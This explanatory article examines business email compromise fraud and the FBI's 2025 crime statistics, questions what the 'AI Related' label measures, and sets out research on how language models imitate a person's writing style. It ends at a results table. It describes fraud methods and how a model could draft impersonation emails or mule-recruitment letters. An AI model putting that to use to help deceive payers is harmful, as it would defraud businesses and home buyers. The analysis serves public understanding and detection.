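# Business email compromise and AI-written impersonation in the FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report

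## How business email compromise works

Business email compromise (BEC) is a fraud in which a criminal poses as someone the victim does business with, usually by email, and tricks the victim into sending them money or sensitive data. The criminal might pose as the victim's boss, a supplier, an employee or a lawyer. The bank often notices nothing odd, because the person ordering the payment is authorized to do so and believes it is genuine. American victims report the fraud to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects online crime complaints and publishes yearly totals. In 2025, BEC had the second-highest reported losses, at $3.05 billion, after investment fraud.

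The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* defines business email compromise (BEC) to include scams against "businesses or individuals working with suppliers and/or businesses regularly performing wire transfer payments", so a couple buying a house can be victims just as a company can. The definition covers phone numbers and virtual meeting applications as well as email. The criminal takes control of one of these channels through social engineering (tricking people) or by breaking into a computer, and uses it to cause a transfer that nobody properly authorized.

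In many cases of business email compromise (BEC), nobody breaks into anything. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury office that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, also includes emails sent from a forged or near-identical address in its *Updated Advisory on Email Compromise Fraud Schemes Targeting Vulnerable Business Processes* (2019). FinCEN uses a separate term, email account compromise, for attacks on personal accounts. IC3 counts both as BEC, so the two agencies' numbers may not cover the same cases.

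In a typical case, the criminal chooses a target, learns who pays whom, obtains an identity to write from, makes the request and then moves the money.

### Choosing a target and learning who pays whom

Investigators know least about how criminals choose their targets. In 2016, IC3 wrote in *Business E-mail Compromise* that how victims were selected was "largely unknown", and that they ranged from small firms to large corporations in all kinds of trades. FinCEN partly explained the choice in 2019, saying that organizations whose dealings are public make attractive targets and naming education, real estate and agriculture. In real estate, for example, listing sites show that a home is "under contract" and how to reach the agent, as IC3 pointed out in July 2018 in *Business E-mail Compromise The 12 Billion Dollar Scam*.

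The criminal then studies the target to build what a Justice Department graphic calls a profile of the company and its executives. Some of the information comes from company websites and social media. Some comes from phishing, which uses deceptive messages to ask for names, travel dates or passwords; phishing tailored to one person or organization is called spear phishing. Criminals also use malicious software to read real email threads about billing, according to the FBI explainer *Business Email Compromise*. IC3's 2022 *Business Email Compromise* describes how, after the pandemic moved office work online, some criminals used an employee's hijacked email to sit in on video meetings and learn how the business ran day to day.

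According to FinCEN, whether a scheme succeeds and how much it takes often depend on how well the criminal knows the victim's normal routine and how weak the victim's checks are. FinCEN's analysts based this judgement on bank reports. It fits what IC3 saw in complaints in 2016, when criminals asked for sums close to the victim's usual payments and sent fake executive emails while the real executive was travelling.

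### An identity to write from

The criminal now needs an address the victim will trust, and there are three ways to get one.

**Spoofing** means forging the sender details so that an email appears to come from somebody else's address. The sending software fills in the "From" line, so a criminal can falsify it. Replies go to the real person unless the forger sets a different reply address. Email authentication is a set of checks meant to catch this kind of forgery by verifying that a message came from the domain it names.

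A **lookalike domain** is a domain that the criminal registers because it resembles a real company's. IC3 gave the example of a hyphen where the real name has an underscore. The RCMP (2026), Canada's federal police, warned businesses in Moncton, New Brunswick, about addresses with a single altered letter or an added space or punctuation mark. Since the criminal owns the domain, replies go to the criminal's inbox. The message can also pass the authentication checks because it did come from the domain it names.

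**Account takeover** means gaining control of a real person's mailbox and writing from it. The criminal then has the correct address, can copy from old correspondence, and can reply within existing threads. The main difficulty is keeping the owner from noticing, and a criminal can set up a mail rule that hides replies. Presumably for this reason, IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* advised in June 2018 watching mail servers for changes to such rules.

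Criminals also combine mailbox break-ins with imitation accounts. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in Arizona described a scammer who breaks into a third party's mailbox and then writes from a separate account that copies the third party's name, logo and even font (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, *U.S. Attorney's Office and FBI Phoenix Highlight Email Scams and Preventive Measures*). The scammer takes the facts used in these emails from the hijacked mailbox.

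A yearly survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate finance staff, gives a rough idea of how common each method is. Of the 465 professionals who responded to AFP (2026), 74% said their organizations had encountered BEC in 2025, and 39% said they had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of the survey by the organization behind the US ACH payment network, adds that 85% received spoofed emails and more than half received emails from lookalike domains. The 85% may well include lookalike addresses, because Nacha defines a spoofed email as one that appears to come from a trusted source, and the RCMP uses "spoofing" for lookalike addresses. All of these figures cover emails that reached inboxes, whether or not the fraud succeeded.

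### The request

Most BEC emails tell one of a few standard stories.

In what is often called CEO fraud, the criminal poses as a senior manager and writes to the employee who processes wires to request an urgent payment. The employee is reluctant to question the boss, and the criminal adds time pressure or secrecy to discourage a second opinion. IC3 has also described criminals who invited staff to an online meeting, showed a still picture of the chief executive with no sound or with fake audio, blamed a bad connection, and typed the payment instructions into the chat. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes a more recent case in which a criminal used a deepfake video call to pose as a finance chief and ask for an urgent payment over WhatsApp. A company rule requiring extra validation stopped the attempt.

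In vendor impersonation, the criminal writes as a supplier and either announces a new account number or puts it on an invoice without comment. The message needs no dramatic story because the victim already expects to pay. One respondent told AFP of a scammer who took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which staff processed as normal through every approval step. This version seems to have become more common early on. The ABA Banking Journal (2019) reported from FinCEN's data that executive impersonation fell between 2017 and 2018 while fraudulent vendor and client invoices rose. FinCEN also found that fake invoices generally involved larger sums than CEO fraud, probably because the victim is used to large bills from that sender.

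In the payroll change, the criminal poses as an employee and asks the human resources or payroll department to send the employee's wages to a different account. According to IC3's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* (2019), the new account often leads to a prepaid card.

Home purchases suit this fraud unusually well because the buyer has to send a very large sum, perhaps once in a lifetime, to a firm they have never paid before, and expects the instructions by email. Shortly before the money is due, the criminal writes as the lawyer or the title company (the firm that checks ownership and handles the closing). According to the FBI, people closing on a home in August 2025 wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their attorneys. Criminals also pose as lawyers to defraud businesses. In 2016, IC3 described them claiming to handle confidential matters and calling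 at the end of the day or week, as foreign banks were about to close.

Some requests are for data rather than money. Just before the 2016 tax season, criminals posing as executives began asking for employees' W-2 forms, the US wage and tax statements. IC3 noted that some organizations fell for this even though they had spotted and avoided fraudulent payment requests.

### Moving the money

BEC victims mostly pay by bank transfer. Wire transfers and ACH payments, the two main types in the US, make up 86% of the transactions in BEC complaints for 2025, according to the FBI's breakdown. Wires are fast and hard to reverse, while ACH payments are processed in batches.

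The money usually goes first to a mule account, a bank account that receives stolen money and passes it on, often in the name of someone the criminals have recruited or deceived. Criminals recruit some mules through romance scams, courting someone online and then talking them into opening accounts. IC3 said these accounts typically stay in use for only a short time. In March 2025, a Missouri senior citizen who was closing on a property received wire instructions, supposedly from the title company, for more than $1.3 million. The FBI reports that the owner of the receiving account was the victim of a different scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

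The money may leave the mule account as cash, checks or another transfer. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) reported that stolen money often passed through banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong in 2023.

### An invented example: the $48,000 invoice

The following case is made up, though every part of it has a counterpart in the official accounts above.

A shop-fitting firm with 20 employees and one bookkeeper owes its longtime timber supplier $48,000 on a genuine invoice due at the end of the month. On a Tuesday the bookkeeper receives an email from the supplier's usual contact. It gives the right invoice number and amount, says the supplier has changed banks, and asks the firm to pay into the new account. The bookkeeper updates the supplier's record. The owner recognizes the order and approves the payment, and the wire goes out on Thursday. By the weekend the money mule who holds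 the new account has sent most of the money on. Three weeks later the supplier phones to ask why the invoice is still unpaid.

The criminal could have impersonated the supplier in any of the three ways. With a spoofed email, the bookkeeper sees the supplier's real address, but the message came from elsewhere. With a lookalike domain, one character in the address is wrong. With account takeover, the message comes from the supplier's real email account and appears in the same thread as last month's correspondence, and the only false detail the bookkeeper could check is the bank account number.

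### What a language model could add

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is software trained on large amounts of text that writes new text on request. Its obvious use in BEC is to write the fraudulent request. The FBI warns that "chat generators" can quickly produce official-sounding emails that mimic a chief executive, and adds that not all BEC tactics involve AI. A model could write in a language the criminal speaks badly, imitate the supplier's style from a few old emails, and answer the bookkeeper's questions. It could also help with research, by summarizing a company's website or finding unpaid invoices in a stolen mailbox. It is less useful for assuming an identity or collecting the money, because text alone supplies neither a mailbox nor a bank account, although a model could draft the phishing email that steals a password or the love letters that recruit a mule.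 (Voice cloning, which the FBI also mentions, imitates a person's speech and needs other software.) How much a model helps depends on the case, since a criminal who already controls the timber supplier's mailbox can copy last month's email and change the account number.

### The fraud before language models

BEC was a large-scale crime well before criminals had AI tools. In its July 2018 notice, IC3 counted 78,617 incidents between October 2013 and May 2018, with reports from 150 countries and an "exposed" loss of $12.5 billion. That figure includes attempted thefts as well as successful ones, so it overstates what criminals got. The notice describes familiar methods, such as spoofed emails to home buyers, money mules recruited through romance scams, and follow-up phone calls that some victims could not tell from real ones.

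In 2016 IC3 described the fraudulent wire requests as "well-worded, specific to the business being victimized". In the same notice, it also asked victims to report poorly worded or ungrammatical emails, so the quality must have varied, and software could have improved the worst of them.

IC3's *Business Email Compromise*, published in May 2022, put cumulative exposed losses at $43.3 billion by the end of 2021. IC3's 2024 notice put them at $55.5 billion by the end of 2023. More than three quarters of the later total had therefore accumulated almost a year before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

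## What the FBI counted for 2025, and what its AI label measures

The $3.05 billion that IC3 recorded for BEC in 2025 is the total of losses reported in complaints, so it depends on who complained, what they wrote and how IC3 classified the complaints. The new AI figures depend even more on these factors. The FBI released both on April 6, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

### How a complaint becomes a statistic

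The FBI counts a BEC case when the victim, or someone such as a bookkeeper filing for an employer, submits a complaint on IC3's website. The number of complaints can differ from the number of victims or crimes because one person can file twice about the same payment.

IC3 analysts then review complaints "as appropriate", according to the FBI's data appendix, and assign them a crime type and an adjusted loss. The FBI does not publish how many complaints analysts review. Almost 3,000 arrive on an average day, so analysts seem unlikely to read each one closely.

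The adjusted loss is a complaint's loss figure after review. IC3 converts foreign currencies to dollars where it can and tries to remove losses reported twice, though the duplicate complaints may stay in the complaint count. The appendix does not make clear whether analysts also subtract money that a bank later freezes or returns.

Each complaint gets exactly one crime type, but a single BEC case can fit several. If a criminal tricks a supplier's clerk into giving up a password, takes over the mailbox and sends the supplier's customers a false invoice, the clerk might file under phishing and a customer under BEC. The FBI therefore probably counts some BEC losses under other crime types.

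The phishing figures give some reason to suspect that the sorting also changes over time. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints fell from 298,878 to 191,561 while phishing losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million, raising the average loss per complaint from about $63 to about $1,100. The FBI does not explain the change. Phishing may have become that much more costly, or IC3 may have started sorting complaints differently.

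The last labels are the descriptors, which record a medium or tool that the criminal used, such as cryptocurrency. A descriptor becomes available only after someone selects a crime type, and IC3 uses it "for tracking purposes only". IC3 counts a BEC complaint that mentions AI under both BEC and the AI descriptor, so adding the two totals would count the same money twice.

The FBI describes its statistics as an assessment at one point in time, and a complaint's crime type or loss can change as an investigation goes on.

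### BEC in 2025

IC3 counted 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, or 2.5% of all complaints. That puts BEC ninth among crime types by number of complaints, 80 ahead of employment fraud. BEC losses came to $3,046,598,558, or 14.6% of the $20.877 billion total. An FBI brochure ranks BEC second by losses, behind investment fraud at $8.6 billion and ahead of tech support fraud at $2.1 billion.

Dividing losses by complaints gives about $123,000 per BEC complaint, the highest of IC3's 26 crime types. Investment fraud is close behind at about $118,500. The average for all complaints is $20,699.

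The typical BEC victim probably lost less than the average of $123,000, and perhaps much less, because a few very large cases pull the average up. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon reported a loss of more than $6 million, about 50 times the average. The FBI's tables give totals but no medians.

The total also includes victims outside the United States. IC3 received complaints from more than 200 countries in 2025, and these account for almost $1.6 billion of the losses across all crime types.

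### The figures since 2019

The FBI received almost as many BEC complaints in 2019, before ChatGPT was released, as in 2025. Its *2019 Internet Crime Report* lists 23,775, only 4% fewer. The table also includes 2020, from the FBI's report for that year, and the three years that the 2025 report compares.

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average per complaint | Share of all IC3 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
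| 2019 | 23,775 | about $1.7 billion | about $72,000 | about 49% |
| 2020 | 19,369 | about $1.8 billion | about $93,000 | about 43% |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2,946,830,270 | about $137,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2,770,151,146 | about $129,000 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3,046,598,558 | about $123,000 | 15% |

Reported BEC losses rose 3.4% from 2023 to 2025, less than US consumer prices, so they fell slightly in real terms. Over the same two years, total IC3 losses grew by about two thirds, investment fraud losses grew by 89%, and tech support fraud losses more than doubled. Of the ten costliest crime types in the FBI's brochure, only data breaches had slower growth in losses than BEC. If language models had made BEC several times more profitable, we would expect reported losses to have climbed steeply from 2023 on, as criminals took up the new tools.

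BEC complaints rose 15.5% in 2025, roughly in line with the 17% rise in total complaints. The 17% is measured from the 859,532 complaints that HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives for 2024.

This is decent evidence against the strongest claim, that AI has multiplied what BEC victims report losing, but weak evidence about any smaller effect. The yearly total depends on what criminals attempt and on how well victims, banks and email filters stop them, and all of them have had time to adapt since 2023. AI could have improved the emails while companies got better at checking payments, leaving losses roughly unchanged. Without AI, losses might have fallen a good deal. Some criminals may also have moved to cryptocurrency investment scams, where losses have grown much faster.

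Losses have risen about 80% since 2019, but inflation explains a fair part of that. Consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter, which leaves a real increase of something like 40%. Part of the rise in the average loss per complaint also came two years before ChatGPT was released. The average went from about $72,000 in 2019 to about $93,000 in 2020, while the number of complaints fell by almost a fifth.

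The category has also changed since 2019, when the FBI called it BEC/EAC (EAC stands for email account compromise) and described criminals who mostly worked by compromising email accounts. The 2025 definition goes beyond email. In 2019 the FBI was also seeing requests for gift cards and a growing number of payroll diversions, which presumably involve smaller sums than a supplier's invoice. If the count now includes fewer of these cases, the average loss would have risen even if the typical invoice fraud took the same amount as before.

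The average loss per complaint has fallen every year since 2023. This may be because language models let less skilled criminals go after smaller targets, which leads to more cases with smaller losses. But the numbers would look the same if more victims of small frauds had filed complaints.

### Older complainants

People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 4,566 of the BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of $568 million. Their losses were up 48% from $385 million in 2024, and that increase accounts for about two thirds of the total rise in BEC losses.

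The data are too imprecise to show that criminals have turned to older people, for example those buying a retirement home. The FBI notes that a complainant over 60 may be reporting for a business or personally, so a 62-year-old finance director who files for her company is counted with a retired couple. Giving an age is also optional, and about 5,300 BEC complaints, with around $819 million in losses, don't include one. If more people gave their age in 2025 than in 2024, part of the increase would be an artefact of that change.

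The ages reported to IC3 may not always be those of the victims. IC3 lists 73 BEC complaints from people under 20, with losses of $15.1 million, an average of about $207,000. Few teenagers have that much money to wire, so presumably some were filing for an employer or a relative, and some selected the wrong age group.

### What the AI label counts

IC3's only criterion for the descriptor "AI Related" is that the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". In 2025, IC3 applied it to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints) with adjusted losses of $893,346,472 (4.3% of all losses).

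These figures can't show whether the use of AI in fraud is growing, because there is no earlier year to compare them with. IC3 did not capture the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024, and an FBI state page for 2024 has descriptors for cryptocurrency but none for AI. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) noted that the 2025 report's AI section was the first in IC3's 25 years.

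A reference to AI does not establish that AI was used, but the two are often conflated. In the same report that defines its AI label, the FBI writes of "BEC scams involving AI" and of romance scams with a "likely AI-nexus". Reporters also blurred the distinction. The headline of FOX 5 New York's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* described the $893 million as money stolen in AI-enabled scams.

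The FBI's announcement, which HSToday carried, put AI-related complaints "among the costliest". They average about $40,000 each, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in AI-labelled complaints. The remaining AI-labelled complaints average about $14,500, which is below the average for all complaints.

IC3 labelled 135 BEC complaints as AI-related, or 0.5% of all BEC complaints. Losses from these complaints were $30,256,592, or 1.0% of all BEC losses. The table compares these figures with those for some other crime types, using shares calculated from the FBI's counts.

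| Crime type | All complaints | AI-labelled complaints | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment/stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
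| BEC | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

The average loss in the 135 BEC complaints with the AI label was about $224,000, compared with about $122,000 in those without it. With only 135 cases, it is hard to tell whether AI makes BEC more lucrative. Victims in the labelled cases lost about $14 million more in total than they would have at the average for unlabelled complaints, and two cases as large as the one in Oregon would account for most of that. Companies that lose a lot may also investigate harder and write longer complaints, in which AI is more likely to come up.

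### What the label misses and what it wrongly includes

The bookkeeper at the shop-fitting firm, for example, receives an email that appears to come from the timber supplier, with the right invoice number and a new bank account. Weeks later she learns that it was a fraud and files a complaint. She can describe the email, the amount and the account, but she can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote the message, and neither can her bank or the real supplier. If she doesn't mention AI, the complaint doesn't get the label, even if a model wrote the email.

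A fake voice or video call, however, can be exposed when the finance chief who seemed to be on it says she never was. The 135 cases may therefore lean towards cloned voices and deepfake video, although the FBI does not break them down.

Cryptocurrency is a good comparison because victims who pay with it generally know it. In 2025, IC3 attached its cryptocurrency descriptor to 1,526 BEC complaints, eleven times as many as received the AI descriptor, even though BEC victims mostly pay by bank transfer.

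The low rates for BEC and phishing fit this too. Of all 26 crime types, only phishing and ransomware had a smaller share of AI-labelled complaints than BEC. Phishing and BEC deceive people mostly through written messages, where victims would find AI hardest to notice. Harassment and extortion, where a victim may be looking at a fake picture of themselves, have higher rates. But the same pattern would appear if BEC criminals used AI less, perhaps because a hijacked mailbox already gives them what they need to write a convincing email.

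The label can also overcount, because any reference to AI is enough. A bookkeeper might write that an email was so polished that ChatGPT must have written it, when the writer was a fluent human. An investor might complain about a website that promised profits from an "AI trading bot", where the AI was only part of the sales pitch. Complaints like this could help explain why investment fraud has the highest rate in the table, though the FBI's explanation is that scammers use AI to run thousands of conversations at once and to fake celebrity endorsements.

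The oddest category is copyright and counterfeiting, where IC3 labelled only 63 complaints as AI-related, but those complaints account for $10.1 million of the $26.7 million in losses, or 38%. The FBI does not describe them. A writer's complaint that an AI company had copied her books would fit the definitions of both the category and the AI label, even though nobody had used AI to deceive her.

The definition doesn't guarantee that every labelled case involved AI, so the $30 million is not strictly a minimum for AI's part in BEC.

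### Does the gap show that victims fail to notice AI?

In its paragraph on investment scams, the FBI compares the $632 million in AI-labelled losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion, and describes the total as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved".

That does not follow, because victims would leave AI out of their complaints whether criminals had not used it or had used it without the victims noticing. The $8 billion is consistent with both explanations.

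It helps to write the problem down. Let *p* be the share of BEC cases in which the criminal used AI, *s* the chance that the complaint mentions AI when the criminal did use it, and *f* the chance that the complaint mentions AI when the criminal did not. Then

labelled share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The labelled share for BEC is about 0.55%. This share depends on how often criminals used AI, how many of the victims in those cases mentioned it, and how many other victims mentioned AI wrongly (*f*), so it can't establish any one of these alone. If *f* is zero, criminals could have used AI in half of all BEC cases, with about 1 in 90 of those victims mentioning it. They could also have used it in 5% of cases, with about 1 in 9 victims mentioning it, or in 0.55% of cases, with every victim mentioning it. If *f* is 1 in 180, the labelled share would be about 0.55% even if no BEC case involved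 AI.

That last possibility is hard to believe, because it is easy to get a chatbot to write a business email. The FBI may well be right that many victims do not notice the use of AI, and the bookkeeper's position makes this likely. But if so, the label's count will be low almost regardless of how much criminals use AI, which makes it a poor measure of that use.

Another sign that the inference is wrong is that it always treats less evidence of AI as evidence of more hidden AI. AI-labelled complaints made up 7% of investment losses. If they had made up only 1%, the FBI could have made the same claim more forcefully, because even more victims would have failed to realize that AI was involved.

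Settling this would require knowing *p* or *s* from another source. Researchers could collect the original emails from a random sample of BEC complaints and test them for signs of machine writing. Investigators could also seize a gang's computers, see which emails it wrote with a model, and check how many victims of those emails mentioned AI to IC3.

The FBI makes this argument only about investment scams. For BEC, it reports the $30 million without drawing that conclusion.

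### Complaints missing from the AI table

The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by crime type does not add up to its headline total. The rows sum to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, while the headline total is 22,364 complaints and $893.3 million. The table gives no crime type for the remaining 8,868 complaints (40%) and about $95 million.

The main table of crime types is also incomplete. Its rows add up to 768,452 complaints out of 1,008,597, so about 24% of complaints and roughly $580 million in losses are missing.

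IC3's state pages include a category, "No Lead Value", that the national tables leave out. On the Alabama page, it holds 1,128 complaints and $0 in losses. With that row included, the crime types on the page add up to 9,934 complaints, two short of the 9,936 that the national report gives for the state. The dollar amounts match to within a dollar. The category also appears on an FBI page with 2016 figures. Its name suggests complaints that gave investigators nothing to follow up, but the 2025 report does not define it.

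The FBI does not say whether the missing AI complaints went into "No Lead Value". That category could account for the missing complaints, but because it has no losses, it could not explain the missing $95 million.

The report also gives two different figures for the overlap between AI and cryptocurrency. The AI section lists 7,623 complaints with both descriptors and $658.7 million in losses, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712 complaints and $741.6 million. The report doesn't explain this difference either.

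Some of the 8,868 unplaced complaints might belong with the 135 for BEC. Even if all of the missing $95 million came from BEC, which is very unlikely, AI-labelled losses would be about 4% of the BEC total.

### Victims who never file

All of these totals leave out losses that victims did not report to IC3. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), first published in March using the 2024 figures, attempts to correct for this. It relies on a 2017 survey of 51,200 adults by the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which 14% of financial fraud victims had reported the fraud to the authorities. If 14% of losses are reported to IC3, actual losses are about 7.1 times the total it records.

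In July the Consumer Federation of America applied the same multiplier to the FBI's 2025 figures. This raised total losses from $20.9 billion to $148.2 billion, AI-labelled losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion, and BEC losses to $21,630,849,762, a figure more precise than the method can support.

The method assumes that the share of money reported equals the share of victims who report. If one of ten victims loses $1 million and files a complaint, while the other nine lose $1,000 each and don't, only 10% of the victims have reported but 99% of the money is on record. Multiplying by ten would turn a true loss of about $1 million into $10 million. The Consumer Federation of America concedes that people may be more likely to report large losses and that reporting differs between types of scam, and in an appendix it defends using a single rate.

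The result also depends heavily on the choice of survey. The group calls 14% conservative, and some of the other estimates it collects are lower. A former head of IC3 estimated that 10 to 12% of victims file, and research for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that 2.6% report to a government agency. But in a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam said they had contacted law enforcement. Applied to BEC, Pew's rate gives about $12 billion and the Federal Trade Commission's about $117 billion.

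The assumption seems especially weak for BEC, because the survey asked adults about fraud and many BEC victims are companies. A firm that has just wired $123,000 to a criminal has a strong reason to report it quickly, since the FBI may be able to get the money frozen. It also has a reason not to report if it worries about what customers will think. In its March press release, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) described its estimate as covering only direct losses to individuals, although the IC3 total it multiplied includes losses by businesses.

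The AI estimate has all of these problems as well as those of the label. Because AI is a descriptor, the $148.2 billion already includes the $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, although the Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced in July that such fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The multiplier also can't show how much of BEC involves AI. It raises the $30 million to about $215 million, which is still 1% of the scaled-up BEC total.

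## How a language model imitates a person's writing

In May 2026 the Epoch Times reported that AI-generated emails mimic the writing styles of executives, vendors and accountants. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a victim advocacy group, wrote in *How Can AI Make Scams Harder to Detect?* (2025) that criminals can copy a real company's "logos, wording, tone, and formatting with high accuracy".

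When fraud investigators call the new emails convincing, they are often referring to what the criminal knows rather than how well the email imitates someone's writing. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, the forensic accountant Clay Kniepmann calls it "the same scheme", made more believable because AI can fill in the gaps with public information. That could be true even if no model could imitate a person's prose.

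### Grammar, tone, knowledge and style

Claims about AI and "writing style" often conflate correct grammar, a professional tone, knowledge of the business and the habits of one particular writer. Suppose the shop-fitting firm's bookkeeper hears most weeks from Dave, the usual contact at the timber supplier. Dave skips the greeting, joins his sentences with dashes and calls every invoice "the damage". A criminal's email could have perfect grammar but read like a school essay, or sound professional but get the order wrong. It could also give the right order number, amount and due date in clean business English, and the bookkeeper might still think it didn't sound like Dave.

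Any current chatbot can manage the grammar and the tone. A scammer also needs information about the target, which a model can help collect faster. Mike Britton of the email security company Abnormal AI told Axios in *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) that scammers can use chatbots to compile dossiers on the sales teams of every Fortune 500 company within minutes. Britton's company sells protection against such emails, so he has an interest in making the threat sound large, but chatbots are well able to do the task he describes.

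An email can feel personal just because the sender seems to know about the recipient. *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built* (Strauss, 2026) describes authors whose inboxes are full of marketing and book club scams that seem to come from someone who has read their book and biography. Most of these authors have presumably never heard from the supposed sender, so they have no earlier emails to compare the style with.

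Only the last of the four, Dave's own habits, is the kind of style that matters for impersonating him, and it is by far the hardest to get right.

### How a model continues a pattern

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, given all the text so far. If that text includes several of Dave's emails, the model gives a higher probability to a dash where most writers would put a full stop, and to "the damage" where they would put "the invoice". Nobody has to describe Dave's habits to the model, and the model doesn't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one person's writing so that the habits become part of the model. This takes more text and skill.

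The model draws on its training as well as the examples, and training usually gives it a strong tendency towards smooth, slightly formal prose. A few pages of Dave's writing do little to counter that tendency, especially for habits that appear only once in every few emails. In an earlier experiment with product reviews, Thompson and Ishihara found that ChatGPT reverted to its own hyperbolic vocabulary when they gave it one example of a person's writing.

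How much of a person's writing a criminal can imitate depends mostly on whether they have broken into a mailbox. Without one, they have public material such as social media posts, interviews and the company website. This may be a poor guide to how an executive writes to the accounts department, and a colleague may have written some of it. A hijacked mailbox can hold a large number of the executive's own emails, including past ones to the person the criminal wants to deceive. One employee of Enron, the energy company whose emails became public after its collapse, had 3,462 files in a single folder of sent mail.

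### Measuring a writing style

The simplest measures of style count very common words rather than conspicuous habits. People use "the" and "and" at different rates, and few notice their own rate or anyone else's. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows used these differences to create a measure now called Burrows's Delta.

For each common word, the analyst first works out how far a text's rate lies from the average across a reference group of writers, in units of the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much writers typically differ). This standardised rate is

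*z* = (rate in the text − average rate) ÷ standard deviation

Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the two texts' *z* values over *n* words:

Delta = (|*z*₁(A) − *z*₁(B)| + … + |*zₙ*(A) − *zₙ*(B)|) ÷ *n*

A smaller Delta means a closer match. Standardising stops "the", which is far more frequent than the other words, from swamping them.

This example uses three words and invented rates per 1,000 words, with *z* values in brackets. One column covers a large collection of Dave's past emails, and the other two cover batches of emails whose author is uncertain.

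| Word | Average writer | Standard deviation | Dave's past emails | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 8 | 42 (−1.0) | 44 (−0.75) | 54 (+0.5) |
| and | 26 | 5 | 31 (+1.0) | 30 (+0.8) | 28 (+0.4) |
| I | 20 | 10 | 30 (+1.0) | 28 (+0.8) | 15 (−0.5) |

Batch A differs from Dave by 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2, so its Delta is about 0.22. Batch B differs by 1.5, 0.6 and 1.5, so its Delta is 1.2. Batch A is a much better match. No fixed value of Delta proves authorship, so an analyst would want to see how close other plausible writers come. Real applications use a hundred or more words rather than three.

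### Why 60 words are not enough

Suppose the bookkeeper has only one email of 60 words. At his usual rate of 42 per 1,000, Dave would use "the" about two and a half times, but the actual count must be a whole number. If he uses it three times, the rate is 50 per 1,000 and the *z* is 0, which is 1.0 away from his usual −1.0. If he uses it four times, the rate is 67 and the *z* is +2.1, which is 3.1 away. One extra "the" can therefore change the three-word Delta by about 0.7, which is most of the gap between batches A and B.

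The general problem is chance variation. If a writer's true rate for a word is *p*, and each word is treated as an independent draw, the observed rate in a text of *N* words has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

With *p* = 0.042 and *N* = 60, this comes to about 26 per 1,000 words, more than three times the standard deviation between different writers in the table. With 2,000 words, it falls to about 4.5 per 1,000, a little over half that standard deviation. Adding words to the list has limited benefit because most of them won't appear in a 60-word email.

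Researchers who test authorship therefore use much longer texts. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) used Twitter data to compare 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of disputed text with 2,000 tokens by a known author.

Short emails can still carry some evidence of who wrote them if there are enough to learn from. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, Dube (2025) trained software on 369 emails from each of two Enron employees to detect whether a new message came from that sender. The software used sequences of characters rather than just common words, and Dube reports high accuracy even though many of the emails were short.

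But Dube's test was fairly easy. For the AI-written fakes, he had GPT-4 rewrite one employee's emails in the tone of the *New York Times* rather than in the employee's own style. The other fakes were emails by different Enron staff and fraud emails from another dataset, so the software may have relied partly on topic to tell them apart. A criminal who imitated the employee's style and wrote about a subject the employee often discussed would be harder to catch.

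### How well models imitate ordinary people

Much early research tested how well models imitate famous authors and politicians, whose writing may well have been in the training data. Even so, Mikros found that GPT-4o's literary imitations were consistent with one another but measurably different from the real author's writing, according to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Researchers have since studied imitations of less famous people, more like Dave.

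Wang, Tripto and colleagues (*Catch Me If You Can?*, 2025) used writing by 400 people, including 150 who wrote Enron emails. They gave each language model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a sixth text, then asked it to write the sixth in that person's style. As a baseline, they ran four of the models again with only the summary. Verification software then judged whether each result had the same author as the person's real writing. On human writing, this software was right 88 to 91% of the time.

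| Kind of writing | Judged same author, five samples | Judged same author, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Enron emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
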